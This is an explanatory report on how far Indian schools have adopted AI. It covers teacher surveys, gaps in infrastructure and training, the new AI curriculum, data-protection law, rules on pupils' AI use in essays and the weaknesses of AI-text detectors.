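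If CENTA surveyed this school, it would record 70% of teachers as AI users. If QS I-GAUGE asked the same 40 people how far their school had got with AI, most could reasonably answer "awareness" or "exploration", and nobody would have a good reason to choose "advanced, system-wide integration". Results of 70% and 0% would both be accurate, because the first measures use by individual teachers and the second measures integration across the school.

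The Delhi schools come close to this example. They have smart classrooms, and their teachers typically have administrative support for trying new methods. Teachers there described using AI for the history questions, pupil profiles and slides above. Yet most of the teachers in *Teaching and learning with AI* had learned about AI informally, without guidance or structured training from an institution. Several teachers banned AI-written assignments, and others taught pupils to write better prompts. At one school, a teacher predicted that class 8 pupils would skip an assigned visit to an art museum and use AI instead. The school changed the task so that pupils could visit an art museum wherever they were travelling, but had to photograph themselves beside an exhibit and write about it.

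Campos and Singleton found a similar gap in American schools, where teachers' use of AI was far more common than written policies on it.

Schools could also fairly claim "structured implementation" of AI that few teachers use. For example, a state government could install an AI tutoring program in all its schools, publish a policy and train a coordinator for each building, yet few teachers might ever open the program.

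Even a perfectly accurate figure for teachers' AI use wouldn't be enough to work out the share of schools that use AI, because that share depends on how many users a school needs to count as using it. One example is a hypothetical school with seven teachers, the Indian average, each of whom has a 45% chance of using AI, independently of the others.

| A school counts as using AI if | Share of schools |
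|---|---|
| at least one teacher uses it | 98.5% |
| most of its teachers use it | 39% |
| every teacher uses it | 0.4% |

Actual schools would differ from this table because colleagues influence each other. Half of the AI-using teachers in the Bharat survey first heard of AI from their school or from fellow teachers. Users will therefore cluster in some schools, so fewer schools will have at least one user, and more will have only users, than the table shows. But the choice of definition would still affect the results far more than any plausible error in the 45%, and none of the three definitions requires the school to have decided anything.

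### Preparation, enthusiasm and worry

The surveys broadly agree that teachers use AI mostly for preparation. In the Bharat survey, 77% of the teachers who use it do so to prepare and deliver lessons, and 47% to set or mark tests. Nearly 60% of CENTA's respondents named lesson planning as their main use. JanAI's teachers use it to simplify difficult concepts, think of activities and draft worksheets. In the five-country study, about half of the teachers who prepared lessons with AI every week rarely or never used it while teaching.

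Teachers are also largely positive about AI. In the Bharat survey, 80% of teachers who use AI believe it improves children's learning, and Aguilar found that Indian teachers had significantly more positive beliefs about AI than American ones. These are teachers' opinions, and none of the surveys tested the pupils.

The same teachers worry about AI's effect on pupils, and this worry seems to be most common among those who benefit most from AI. In JanAI's survey, 64% of all teachers were concerned that students could become over-dependent on AI, compared with 86% of those who said AI made them more effective. The share among the remaining teachers must therefore be well below 64%. For example, it would be 42% if the two groups were the same size.

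Aguilar found a similar pattern across the five countries. Teachers who used AI more, or felt readier to use it, were more concerned about students losing creativity. He calls such a teacher an "informed skeptic", someone who uses the tools enough to know their limits. This is plausible, because teachers who have seen a chatbot write a decent essay in seconds know how a pupil could use it. But teachers who use AI may instead have thought more about it and so have more opinions of every kind. The pattern is also weak in Aguilar's data. His statistical model explains only about 6% of the variation in concern about creativity, even though it includes country, age and experience as well as AI use.

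The surveys found different levels of concern about AI replacing jobs. Fear of being replaced hardly came up among JanAI's teachers, even when they answered in their own words. CENTA reported that 34% of its respondents were concerned about AI replacing human jobs in education. That question went to a wider group that included parents and students, so the 34% isn't a figure for teachers alone.

Teachers' confidence about AI exceeds their knowledge of it. Two-thirds of CENTA's respondents rated their expertise at 6 or more out of 10, but only 57% correctly answered a basic question about AI. One question is weak evidence, and if it offered only two answers, guessing would have produced about 50%. But the Bharat survey found a similar gap. Of the teachers who knew that AI could be used for teaching, 46% said they understood how it works, and half of these equated it with a search engine. Children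 were more confident. Of those who knew of generative AI, 85% said they understood it, and 72% of these mistook it for an internet search application.

A teacher who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of search engine has less reason to suspect that it has made something up, because a search engine points to pages that somebody wrote. Teachers may also be careless about what they type in. More than half of the AI users in JanAI's survey had entered a pupil's name, marks or photograph into an AI tool, and those who felt confident about protecting pupils' privacy didn't necessarily behave more safely.

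### The figures that are still missing

No survey so far gives a representative figure for the share of Indian schools that have adopted AI, however adoption is defined. The Bharat survey comes closest to representing teachers and pupils, but it covers ten states and leaves out the most expensive schools. JanAI plans to add more states and publish new results every quarter. These would show whether regular use is growing among government-school teachers, but they would still count teachers rather than schools.

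Central Square Foundation's existing survey could supply the missing figure. Its interviewers have already visited about 1,250 randomly chosen schools to find the 2,500 teachers they surveyed. If they also asked each head whether the school has a written AI policy, pays for any AI tool and has trained its staff, the next edition could report how many schools in those ten states have done each.

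## What would Indian schools need to use AI throughout?

A school that used AI in every class and in its office would need electricity, enough devices, an internet connection, software that works in the language of its lessons, money for running costs, trained teachers and someone in charge. Nearly all Indian schools have electricity, but only a quarter of government schools have a working desktop computer. Teaching pupils about AI is easier, because a school can do much of it with paper and a blackboard.

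### Electricity, devices and internet

In 2025-26, 95% of Indian schools had electricity, 69.9% had computers and 67.4% had internet, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), a summary of the UDISE+ school census. The Ministry of Education (2026) told parliament that only 47.7% had computers and 49.7% had internet in 2022-23.

The 5% without electricity amount to about 73,000 schools. They can't charge tablets or run a computer lab, although their teachers may still use AI to prepare lessons at home. In 2024-25, more than a third of India's schools without electricity were in Uttar Pradesh, and only 31% of schools in Meghalaya had electricity, according to state figures in another reply from the Ministry of Education (2026). These percentages don't show how many hours a day schools have power, and a school with frequent outages can't plan lessons around a computer.

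The figure for computers is much worse for government schools alone. *Years after NEP spoke of digital literacy, 3 of 4 govt schools* (Anand, 2026) reports from the same census that only 25.5% of government schools had a functional desktop in 2025-26, compared with 63.2% of private unaided schools. Only 11.7% of government schools had a functional laptop.

These figures suggest that the 69.9% of all schools with computers includes some without a working desktop or laptop. Even if every school outside the government sector had a computer, at least 56% of government schools would need one to bring the total to 69.9%. But at most 37% of government schools have a working desktop or laptop, even if none has both. The remaining 19% or more presumably have tablets or machines that don't work. Tablets are likely, since the ministry approved 1.57 million of them for teachers of classes 1 to 8 in 2025-26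 alone. Teachers can use these to plan lessons, but one tablet is not enough for a class of thirty.

School size explains part of the gap between government and private schools. Government schools average about 118 pupils and private unaided schools about 289, and larger schools are more likely to own at least one desktop. Government schools with older pupils are somewhat better equipped. Among those that teach class 6 or above, 34% had a computer lab in 2024-25, according to the Ministry of Education (2026).

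The differences between states are larger than the gap between government and private schools. The last column of the table gives 2025-26 figures from Anand, and the others give 2024-25 figures from the ministry's replies.

| State | Electricity, all schools | Internet, all schools | Computers, all schools | Computer lab, government schools with class 6 or above | Functional desktop, government schools |
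|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab | 100% | 88.9% | 99% | 99% | 95.2% |
| Tamil Nadu | 99.7% | 84.9% | 92.6% | 97% | 85.8% |
| Gujarat | 99.9% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 70% | 68.8% |
| West Bengal | 98% | 18.6% | 25.1% | 61% | 18.4% |
| Bihar | 97.5% | 84.8% | 25.2% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 91.2% | 45.7% | 59.2% | 11% | 7.6% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 87.6% | 45.9% | 60.1% | 8% | 6.4% |
| Meghalaya | 30.7% | 26.4% | 19.7% | 13% | 7.6% |
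| India | 93.6% | 63.5% | 64.7% | 34% | 25.5% |

Punjab and Tamil Nadu have equipped nearly all their larger government schools with computers, so government ownership doesn't by itself prevent a school from having them. But the gap between private and government schools within a state can be wide. ThePrint reported that 72% of private schools in Bihar had computers in 2024-25, compared with 16.5% of government schools.

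One desktop is enough for timetables and letters, but a school needs far more computers for pupils to use AI themselves. Kendriya Vidyalayas, a network of schools run by the central government, have a norm of one computer for every 18 students. An average government school would need seven computers to meet it. Even if pupils used all seven throughout a five-hour day, each pupil would get about 18 minutes. Kendriya Vidyalayas are among the best-equipped government schools, but 402 of them fall short of the norm, according to Careers360.

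Schools need internet access to use most chatbots, which run on their developers' computers. Pupils at a school with computers but no connection can type letters and run drills, but they can't use ChatGPT. RACE IAS's *UDISE+ Report* (2025) puts internet access in 2024-25 at 58.6% of government schools and 77.1% of private ones. RACE IAS, a company that coaches candidates for civil service exams, is a second-hand source, but its figures are consistent with the ministry's 63.5% for all schools.

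Schools in different states also lack different things. Bihar has connected most of its schools to the internet but has few computers in them, while Sikkim has computers in 94% of its schools but internet in only 52%. A national programme that bought the same package for every school would waste money in both states.

The census figures may contain sizeable errors. In Jammu and Kashmir, 11,883 schools had internet in 2024-25, but Kashmir Life's *Only 8,550 Of Jammu Kashmir’s 24,228 Schools Have Internet Access* puts the number at 8,550 for 2025-26. More than 3,000 schools may have lost their connections in a year or answered the question differently. Schools supply the data themselves, and the UDISE+ report for 2024-25 carries a disclaimer that uploading is voluntary, although officials at several levels check the entries.

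### Software in the language of the lesson

UDISE+ counts devices and connections but doesn't measure how well software handles a school's teaching language. The nearest official figure is for DIKSHA, the government's online library of teaching material, which has more than 366,000 items in 135 languages, according to Prokerala's *India's digital, education reforms reach over 1.49 lakh schools* (2026). Someone can check a DIKSHA worksheet before any child sees it, but not a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot composes a new one for each question.

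Language models generally work best in languages with a lot of training text, especially English. A program that explains fractions well in English may explain them clumsily or wrongly in a language with little written material online. If it does, the school can use it only in English lessons or with pupils who read English comfortably. Teachers can translate the output, but that takes up some of the time the program was meant to save.

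AI tools would also need to use examples familiar to Indian children. Outlook India's *AI in Education* (2026) says AI tools don't take account of children's cultural context. A word problem about baseball averages, even in perfect Hindi, would puzzle a child who has never seen the game. Before paying for a tool, a school could ask it the same twenty questions in English and in the school's own language, and have a teacher mark both sets of answers.

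### Equipment and running costs

The central government gives a school ₹240,000 to set up two smart classrooms, each with a digital board or screen, and a recurring grant of ₹38,000 for electricity, digital content and similar costs, according to Free Press Journal's *1.46 Lakh Smart Classrooms In Schools Approved Till May 31* (2025). If the recurring grant is annual, it comes to about ₹320 per pupil in an average government school. An AI subscription might qualify as digital content, but the same ₹38,000 would also have to cover electricity.

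Computer labs cost more, an average of about ₹467,000 each for the 36,497 that the ministry approved in 2025-26. (The ministry's table gives no unit. This figure assumes lakh, or hundreds of thousands of rupees, because the entries for smart classrooms then match the ₹240,000 grant in most states.) About 260,000 government schools with class 6 or above had no lab in 2024-25. Equipping them at the 2025-26 rate would take seven years, and probably longer, because some approvals evidently go to schools that already have labs. Punjab received 3,158 approvals, although 99% of its eligible schools had a lab.

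Schools face obstacles besides funding. In 2023-24 the central government allocated ₹5.37 billion for smart classrooms, but only ₹3.69 billion was spent by the end of the year, according to IndiaSpend's *Are Indian Schools Ready For The Digital Age?*. That year, 21.2% of government schools and 34.6% of private schools had a functional smart classroom.

Some approved computer labs also do not work. The ministry had sanctioned 4,205 labs for the Kasturba Gandhi Balika Vidyalayas, which are government boarding schools for girls from disadvantaged groups. Careers360 reported that only 3,143 of them were functional in July 2026, along with 3,088 of 4,381 smart classrooms. Some of the remaining labs, about a quarter of the total, may have broken down and others may never have opened. A state that planned its rollout of AI tools around approved labs would therefore overestimate how many schools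 could use them.

### Teachers' time and training

In 2024-25, 3.38 million children attended the 104,125 schools that had only one teacher. These schools had an average of 32 pupils each, but the average calculated from the ministry's figures was 94 in Bihar and 66 in Uttar Pradesh, compared with 15 in Andhra Pradesh.

A teacher who handles several classes alone has the most to gain from help with preparation and the least time to learn a new tool. Training makes this worse in the short run, because a school with only one teacher has no teacher on the day of a course, while a school with seven can combine classes when one is away. An online course in the evening avoids this but takes up the teacher's own time.

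Training all of India's teachers would also be a daunting task. Two days for each of the 10.3 million would take more than 20 million working days, and teachers would need to repeat some of the training as the software changed. Teachers can use AI without training, and most of those who do at the two Delhi schools taught themselves. But a school can't expect untrained teachers to recognise a false answer or keep pupils' personal details out of a chatbot.

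Training and equipment also depend on each other. A teacher who takes a course on AI tutoring but returns to a school without computers will have forgotten most of the course by the time the school gets them.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which publishes textbooks and runs examinations, recommended more investment in teachers' professional learning in a report of 1 October 2026. Khanna (2026), in *Cambridge Report Urges Teacher Involvement In Shaping India's AI Education Policy*, presents the report as advice on AI in Indian schools generally, but its title, *Shaping AI Policy and Practice in English Language Teaching*, is narrower. The report advises Indian policymakers to work closely with teachers, and recommends that teachers and learners worldwide help design, buy, introduce and evaluate generative AI tools.

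This is sensible advice, and not only for English lessons. A teacher in rural Odisha knows when the connection fails and which words the children won't understand, while an official choosing software in the state capital may know neither. But consultation also takes teachers' time, and a recommendation isn't evidence that pupils learn more from tools their teachers helped to choose. Chatbots are also unusually easy to use in English lessons, because English is the language they handle best.

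### Someone in charge

Using AI throughout a school creates work that no single subject teacher has a reason to do. Someone has to manage the accounts, get broken tablets repaired, decide which pupil data may go into which tool, and cancel a contract when the software is poor. Without such a person, each teacher chooses their own chatbot and the school has no common system.

A large private school can add these duties to an existing post. The average Indian school has seven teachers and is unlikely to have one to spare, so a district or block office would have to do the work for most government schools. At one coordinator for every 50 government schools, India would need about 20,000 coordinators. That is a small number compared with its 10.3 million teachers, but judging by the Kasturba labs, equipment doesn't reach pupils unless someone is responsible for making it work. *School Education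 System in India*, by the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, also lists gaps in governance and school leadership among the system's main challenges, separately from gaps in infrastructure.

### Teaching about AI from class 3

Much of the national plan for AI in schools is about teaching pupils about AI rather than using it to run schools. In October 2025 the Ministry of Education announced that pupils would study AI and computational thinking from class 3, when they are about eight, starting in the 2026-27 session. CBSE, the largest national board, appointed a committee under Karthik Raman of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to develop the curriculum. The ministry planned to train teachers through videos and modules in NISHTHA, its national programme for working teachers.

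Computational thinking means breaking a problem into steps clear enough for a person or a machine to follow. The National Education Policy of 2020 called for more of it, and more mathematics, from the first years of school, and proposed coding from class 6 to class 8. In a class 3 lesson, one child might write instructions for drawing a house and another might follow them exactly, so that both see what happens when a step is missing. Older pupils could sort pictures of cats and dogs by rules they have worked out from examples, then find a picture that the rules get wrong. This exercise needs only paper and teaches them something about how AI learns and why it makes mistakes.

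CBSE had already offered AI as an optional skill subject from class 6 for three years, according to Sharma (2026) in *AI in Schools*. Sharma, the principal of a CBSE school, wrote in July 2026 that the board would introduce AI from class 3 in the current session, and that growing numbers of his pupils and their parents were choosing the subject. Because he favours AI, he may notice keen families more than indifferent ones, but the demand he describes is plausible, given how many children already use chatbots.

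CBSE's decisions don't bind schools that follow a state board, so the rollout in those schools depends on each state. Punjab's education minister said in the summer of 2026 that the state would introduce an AI curriculum the following month. Madhya Pradesh also plans to teach AI in its government schools, although 63,136 of the state's schools have no internet, 38,958 have no computers and 7,718 have no electricity, according to Free Press Journal's *MP's AI Education Push Faces Reality Check As 63,000 Schools Lack Internet* (2026). These announcements and plans don't establish how many classrooms had started teaching AI by late 2026.

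Pupils in the two states could learn the same subject very differently. In Punjab nearly every government school with class 6 or above has a lab, where pupils can test a chatbot and catch its errors, compared with 11% in Madhya Pradesh. A school without a lab could teach the paper exercises well and still give its pupils no practice in judging an AI answer, which is probably the skill they will need most. A school could also use AI in every office and classroom without explaining to pupils how it works. QS I-GAUGE's readiness stages describe use across a school, so progress with the new curriculum needn't move a school up the scale.

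### Is full integration worth pursuing?

Supporters of AI in schools can argue first that it could reduce teachers' workload. If AI saved a teacher half an hour of preparation a day, that would come to 100 hours over 200 school days. The benefit could be greatest in single-teacher schools, where one person may have to prepare work for five classes at once. This supports giving teachers a device and some training, but it doesn't require pupils to use AI or schools to adopt an AI system.

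Families with money can hire a private tutor, and an AI program that answers questions patiently at any hour could give poorer children some of the same help. In a single-teacher school, it could also give one class useful work while the teacher works with another. This would require devices for pupils, software in their language and someone to keep both working. It would help only if children learn more with an AI tutor than without one, and establishing that takes experiments.

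The argument for spending on basics first is that AI tools would leave many children out. A chatbot can't supervise 94 children, notice that one of them is ill, or teach a six-year-old who can't yet read its replies. Many older pupils aren't in school to use one. The Press Information Bureau gives a retention rate of 83.7% for the middle stage and 51.9% for the secondary stage. Since AI tools are most useful to pupils who read and write well, buying them before teaching children to read would mostly benefit those who are already ahead.

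That argument is weaker when money for technology can't be spent on teachers, which is often the case. A state that leaves a smart-classroom grant unspent can't use it for a teacher's salary, and hiring a teacher is a commitment for decades rather than a single purchase like a tablet. But states choose how to use their own revenue, and their officials have limited attention. A state that has thousands of schools with one teacher and puts its best administrators on an AI programme is making a choice about staffing, even if the two budgets are separate.

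People disagree partly because they have different schools in mind. In Punjab or Tamil Nadu, where most government schools have working computers, postponing AI until every other problem is solved would leave equipment the state has already paid for idle. In a one-teacher school in Bihar, a second teacher would almost certainly do more good than any software. "Advanced, system-wide integration" is a poor target for that school even in the long run. If its teacher drafts worksheets with AI on a phone and the children learn computational thinking with cards and chalk, the school would be near the bottom of QS I-GAUGE's scale but might still be making the best use of AI it can.

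## What rules do teachers want, and what rules exist?

In QS I-GAUGE's survey, 91% of teachers want schools to set boundaries, but India appears to have no national rule on how pupils may use AI in homework, essays or projects. The Ministry of Education and its agencies have published lessons and run training and safety campaigns. A law on children's data will apply to schools and AI companies, but its main duties don't begin until May 2027. A school that wants a rule in late 2026 therefore has to write most of it itself.

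### What the 91% agreed on

Teachers' other top priorities were protocols for staff use of AI, cyber safety and academic-integrity frameworks, according to the PTI story in Telangana Today. The story gives no percentages for these three, so their order is unknown.

Staff use of AI, cyber safety and academic integrity would each need their own rules. A staff protocol would set out whether teachers may type a pupil's name, marks or photograph into a chatbot, as more than half of the AI users in JanAI's survey of government-school teachers had done. Cyber safety covers stolen passwords, bullying and faked images, most of which are unrelated to essays. *The perfect storm*, a report on AI and assessment in higher education, defines academic integrity as the expectation that submitted work is the student's own and honestly produced. Teachers can reasonably disagree about whether work is a pupil's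 own if the pupil took the outline from a chatbot but wrote every sentence.

So the 91% doesn't show which boundaries teachers would accept. In the two Delhi schools described earlier, some teachers banned AI-written assignments and others taught pupils to write better prompts, and both groups could have agreed with QS I-GAUGE's statement. If the 91% were evenly split between a ban, AI for ideas only, and free use with disclosure, each rule would have the support of about 30% of all teachers, and any choice a school made would disappoint most of those who had asked for a rule.

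American university staff seem to be in this position. Their definitions of acceptable use vary "wildly", according to Northern Illinois University, and students have to work out each teacher's definition. A survey could measure the disagreement by asking about particular acts, such as whether a Class 10 pupil may have AI correct the grammar of an English essay, and whether she may do so for a history essay.

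Some school leaders would like the authorities to set rules on AI before schools do. Jyoti Arora, a Delhi principal who sits on CBSE's governing body, told ThePrint that broad official guidelines on ethical use would help schools guide their teachers and students. They would also spare principals from having to defend their own schools' rules to parents.

### What the national bodies have issued

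The Ministry of Education is still asking for research. On 1 September 2026, education minister Pralhad Joshi asked the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which writes the national textbooks, to study AI's effects on learning and creativity and to ensure AI is used responsibly (Business Standard, *Joshi urges NCERT to study responsible AI use, protect student creativity*, 2026).

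NCERT followed in October with an introductory module for classes 9 to 12. One of its five units covers data privacy and responsible use, and another covers why AI gets things wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *NCERT releases AI module for Classes 9 to 12* (2026). The module is teaching material, so a pupil could complete it and still not know whether her school allows AI in a science project.

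NCERT has also given teachers some training on the subject. *Safe and Responsible use of AI Tools in Education*, Singh's slides for one of its webinars, warns that generative AI makes traditional plagiarism checks ineffective and that pupils who use unapproved tools may expose personal information. Singh works for a UNESCO institute in New Delhi, and his advice to teachers is not binding. He also assumes that someone has approved some tools.

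CBSE has written more about online safety than about AI in schoolwork. In July 2026 it urged its schools to set up cyber clubs, promote a certificate course in cyber hygiene and hold a monthly awareness day, as PTI reported in Deccan Chronicle's *CBSE Asks Schools to Launch Cyber Safety Drive* (2026). When a member of parliament asked about online harassment in March 2026, CBSE's *Draft Reply of Rajya Sabha Unstarred Question No. 2238* (2026) cited a 2017 circular on responsible digital behaviour, issued five years before ChatGPT was released. The board's new AI curriculum for classes 3 to 8, announced in April in the PIB's *Union Education Minister launches CBSE’s new curriculum on Computational Thinking* (2026), sets out what pupils should learn about AI, not what they may do with it.

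CBSE barred ChatGPT from its public examinations in February 2023, and pupils can't take phones into the exam hall anyway. But in most Class 10 subjects, 20 of the 100 marks come from work assessed by the school, including a portfolio. No CBSE rule on AI was found for this work, where pupils have the most opportunity to use it.

Pupils at schools with a foreign curriculum may have clearer instructions. Since 2023 the International Baccalaureate has allowed its pupils to use AI tools as long as they credit any text or images they take from them. An International Baccalaureate pupil could therefore have a disclosure rule from her examination board, while a pupil of the same age in the same city writes a similar essay with only her teacher's instructions.

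State governments can issue rules for their own schools and boards, so practice may differ between states.

### The law on children's data

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to AI in schools because pupils and teachers type personal information into chatbots. The Act doesn't mention homework or cheating. It defines a child as anyone under 18, which includes nearly every school pupil.

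Under section 9, an organisation that decides how to use a child's personal data must first get a parent's verifiable consent. "Verifiable" means the organisation must check that the person consenting is an identifiable adult, for example through identity details it already holds or a token from a government-backed service. The section also forbids tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertisements at them. The maximum penalty for breaking these rules is ₹2 billion.

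The government's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules of November 2025 exempt educational institutions from the consent requirement and the tracking ban if they track or monitor children only for the institution's educational activities or for the safety of enrolled pupils. A separate exemption covers duties performed under a law in a child's interests, and government schools may be able to use it for some of their work.

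Three cases show how far this reaches:

- A school runs a maths program that records which sums each pupil gets wrong. This is monitoring for an educational activity, so the exemption probably covers it.
- A pupil opens a chatbot account on her phone at home. The chatbot company decides how to use her data, and it isn't a school, so it needs a parent's consent.
- A teacher pastes a pupil's name and marks into his own chatbot account to draft a report. This isn't obviously tracking or monitoring, and the data goes to a company with which the school may have no contract. A cautious school would tell him to remove the name first.

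These duties don't apply yet. Under the 2025 rules, section 9 takes effect in May 2027, eighteen months after the rules were published. Schools that choose an AI product in the 2026-27 session will probably still be using it then, so they have good reason to ask now how the company obtains consent and whether it uses pupils' writing to train its models.

The age limit of 18 is stricter than the chatbot companies' own terms. OpenAI, for example, accepts users from 13 but requires those under 18 to have a parent's permission. On many websites, ticking a box has been enough to claim permission. The Indian rules require more, which could be hard for parents with little experience of online identity checks. In the Bharat survey, children whose mothers can't read were already less likely to use AI, and a difficult consent form could widen that gap.

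### University rules and the problem of similarity

The University Grants Commission (UGC), which regulates Indian universities, has had binding rules on plagiarism since 2018. The penalty depends on how much of a thesis matches existing text. There is no penalty for a match of up to 10%. Above 10% and up to 40%, the student must revise the thesis. Above 40% and up to 60%, the student must wait a year before submitting a revised version. Above 60%, the student loses their registration.

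This scale works badly for AI-generated text, which may not match any existing source. A thesis written entirely by a chatbot could score below 10%, while an honest one with many long quotations could score higher. The definition of plagiarism, passing off someone else's work or ideas as one's own, might still cover AI text, although a chatbot isn't obviously "someone else".

In 2024, a master's student in law at O.P. Jindal Global University went to court with a related argument, that no university rule prohibited AI. The university had failed him after finding that most of an exam submission was AI-generated. It then passed him, and the case ended without a ruling on his argument. One sentence in the exam instructions would have settled whether he could use AI, but the university would still have needed a way to establish whether he had used it.

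### How to write a rule that pupils can follow

A workable rule lists what pupils may use AI for in each piece of work. "Use AI responsibly" is useless to a 15-year-old who needs to know whether she may ask for an outline. The teacher decides what to allow by asking what the pupil is supposed to practise. AI correction defeats the purpose of an English essay meant to improve her sentences. It does little harm in a history essay meant to teach her to weigh causes, but getting a list of causes from a chatbot does a lot.

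Disclosure should be short enough for pupils to bother with. Two sentences at the end of the essay are enough for a pupil to state which tool she used and for what, and what she changed or rejected. Full chat records would give the teacher more evidence, but a teacher with 40 essays won't read 40 transcripts.

Rules also need to vary by age. In August 2026 Dubey reported on the case for age-based rules in language classes, with AI as a learning aid and not a substitute for pupils' own thinking and writing. A primary school might let only the teacher operate the chatbot, on a screen the whole class can see. Middle-school pupils could use a school account during lessons, and older pupils could use one at home for tasks the teacher permits. Such rules fit the stages in the National Education Policy better than a single age limit, although a single limit is easier to enforce.

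The school then has to decide which tools pupils may use. Indian education experts quoted in Rediff's *Experts Urge Schools to Integrate AI Education Responsibly* (2026) recommend limiting pupils to vetted platforms inside a secure school system. *Google's AI Limits Raise Questions for Schools* (Banerjee, 2026) reports that Google plans to restrict AI tools by default on accounts that schools manage. With that default, a school has to make a decision before its pupils get access, whereas with open access pupils can use the tools unless someone changes the setting. But a list of approved tools controls only school accounts. Many pupils will have an unapproved chatbot on a family phone, so the rule about permitted tasks has to apply whatever tool the pupil uses.

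Finally, pupils should know in advance what happens after a breach. For a first offence, it is sensible to have the pupil write a similar piece in class, so that she does the practice she skipped. For repeated breaches, the school could deduct marks and involve parents. A pupil who discloses too much help should get a milder response than one who hides it, because otherwise the disclosure requirement would penalise honest pupils.

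### One Class 10 essay under three levels

A Class 10 teacher who sets a 400-word essay on whether the town should ban plastic bags could choose one of three levels: no AI, AI for ideas and feedback, or AI for drafting. Mike Perkins and colleagues proposed a five-level version of this scheme in *The Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale* (2024).

| What the pupil does | No AI | Ideas and feedback | Drafting |
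|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a chatbot for arguments on both sides | Breach | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed if disclosed |
| Asks it to point out grammar mistakes, then corrects them herself | Breach | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed if disclosed |
| Pastes in a version that the chatbot has corrected | Breach | Breach | Allowed if disclosed |
| Includes a paragraph by the chatbot, after checking its facts | Breach | Breach | Allowed if disclosed |
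| Hands in the chatbot's essay unchanged | Breach | Breach | Breach |

At the no-AI level, the pupils write the essay by hand during a lesson, and the teacher marks the argument and the English. This takes 40 minutes of class time, but the teacher knows who wrote each essay. It is also the only level that works equally well for a pupil without a phone.

If the pupil may use AI for ideas and feedback, she can plan at home. She might ask for objections to a ban and learn that shopkeepers worry about the price of paper bags. She keeps that objection, rejects another as silly, and writes the essay herself. The teacher gives some marks for the plan, which shows what she added to the chatbot's suggestions. The third row of the table is the weak point, because the essay may be the same whether she corrects ten mistakes herself or pastes in a corrected text, and the teacher can't tell from the final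 copy which she did.

At the drafting level, the teacher has to mark something other than the draft, because a chatbot can write 400 competent words about plastic bags in seconds. The pupil could hand in the AI draft with her own corrections beside it. She has to find the source of any figure it gives for the town's plastic waste, and if it recommends a ban without considering shopkeepers, she adds how the ban would affect them. The teacher gives marks for the faults the pupil finds and the improvements she makes, so an unchanged draft earns nothing even if she discloses that she used AI.

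*Talk is cheap* (2025), by Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu, objects that schemes of this kind depend on students obeying instructions about permitted AI use. It argues that teachers should instead change the task so that the assessment stays valid whether or not students obey. This is a strong objection to the middle level, where only the pupil knows whether she stayed within the limit. It doesn't apply to the no-AI level if she writes in class, and it has little force against the drafting level, which forbids little. A school would do best to rely on these two levels for marks that count towards a certificate. The middle level remains useful for ordinary practice, where a pupil who breaks the rule mostly harms her own learning.

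### Why a detector can't settle the matter

AI-text detectors are programs that use statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it, to estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Schools would like to use them because teachers don't trust their own judgement. Intelligent CIO LATAM's *Only a quarter of global university educators confident they can spot AI* reports that only 27% of university educators surveyed felt confident that they could spot AI-generated content, though this doesn't measure how accurately they can. The survey, by the online course company Coursera, included India.

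The early detectors were especially inaccurate for people writing in a second language. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran seven of them on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, probably because learners use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their words easier to predict. Many Indian pupils also write English as a second or third language.

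Detectors have improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best commercial detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, while the open-source one did much worse. But a school may not buy the best detector, new language models can change a detector's accuracy, and low error rates on general English text may not hold for Class 10 pupils in Bihar, or for essays in Hindi or Tamil.

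Even small error rates matter when a school checks every essay. Suppose 40 pupils each write 20 essays a year, AI writes 80 of the 800, and an AI detector catches 90% of the 80.

| Honest essays wrongly flagged | Number of honest essays flagged | Number of AI essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | 72 | 1% |
| 1% | 7 | 72 | 9% |
| 5% | 36 | 72 | 33% |
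| 20% | 144 | 72 | 67% |

At a 1% error rate, an honest pupil who writes 20 essays in a year has an 18% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are random. They probably aren't, because a pupil whose plain style triggers one false flag is likely to trigger another, and the teacher may take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

Even a perfect AI detector wouldn't be enough. It could show that a model produced the words, but the rules may allow that. It would also miss an essay in which a pupil put a chatbot's whole argument in her own words, even though she was meant to practise making the argument. A pupil also can't easily answer a detector's score of 87%, whereas an ordinary plagiarism report shows the matching source, which she and the teacher can compare with her text.

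A flag can still be a reason to look further. The teacher can ask the pupil to explain a paragraph, look at earlier versions of the document, or compare the essay with something she wrote in class. A five-minute conversation about plastic bags will often show whether she understands her essay. These checks can also be wrong, since a shy pupil may explain her work badly, but they give her a chance to reply.

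### Rules in other countries

American schools often have AI policies that their teachers find unclear. The most quoted figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Its chapter summary states that half of middle and high schools have AI policies and that "just 6% of teachers say those policies are clear". Later, the chapter instead describes the 6% as the share of schools that have "clear, comprehensive policies", according to teachers. Constantin (2026) uses the first version in the headline *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*.

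The 6% figure could refer to all teachers or only to those whose schools have a policy. If half of all teachers work in schools with a policy, the first reading means that about 12% of those teachers consider their policy clear and comprehensive. The second means that 3% of all teachers report having such a policy. It is unclear from the chapter which reading is right. "Comprehensive" is also a strict standard, because a policy can clearly ban pupils from submitting AI essays without covering data or staff.

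Students rated their schools more highly than teachers did. Thirty-six percent described their school's policies as extremely clear, although 47% had wanted to use AI for schoolwork but been unsure whether they were allowed to. The 47% figure is more useful for judging a rule, since a rule is meant to remove that uncertainty.

Thirty US states had published guidance on AI in education by January 2026, but most of it isn't binding, and local authorities have to write the policies and vet the tools. Stanford HAI notes that the quality of the result depends on their staff and money. This problem would probably be worse in India, because a school with seven teachers has nobody to examine a software contract. Gallup found that most American teachers who had guidance on using AI for a particular work task said it neither encouraged nor discouraged such use.

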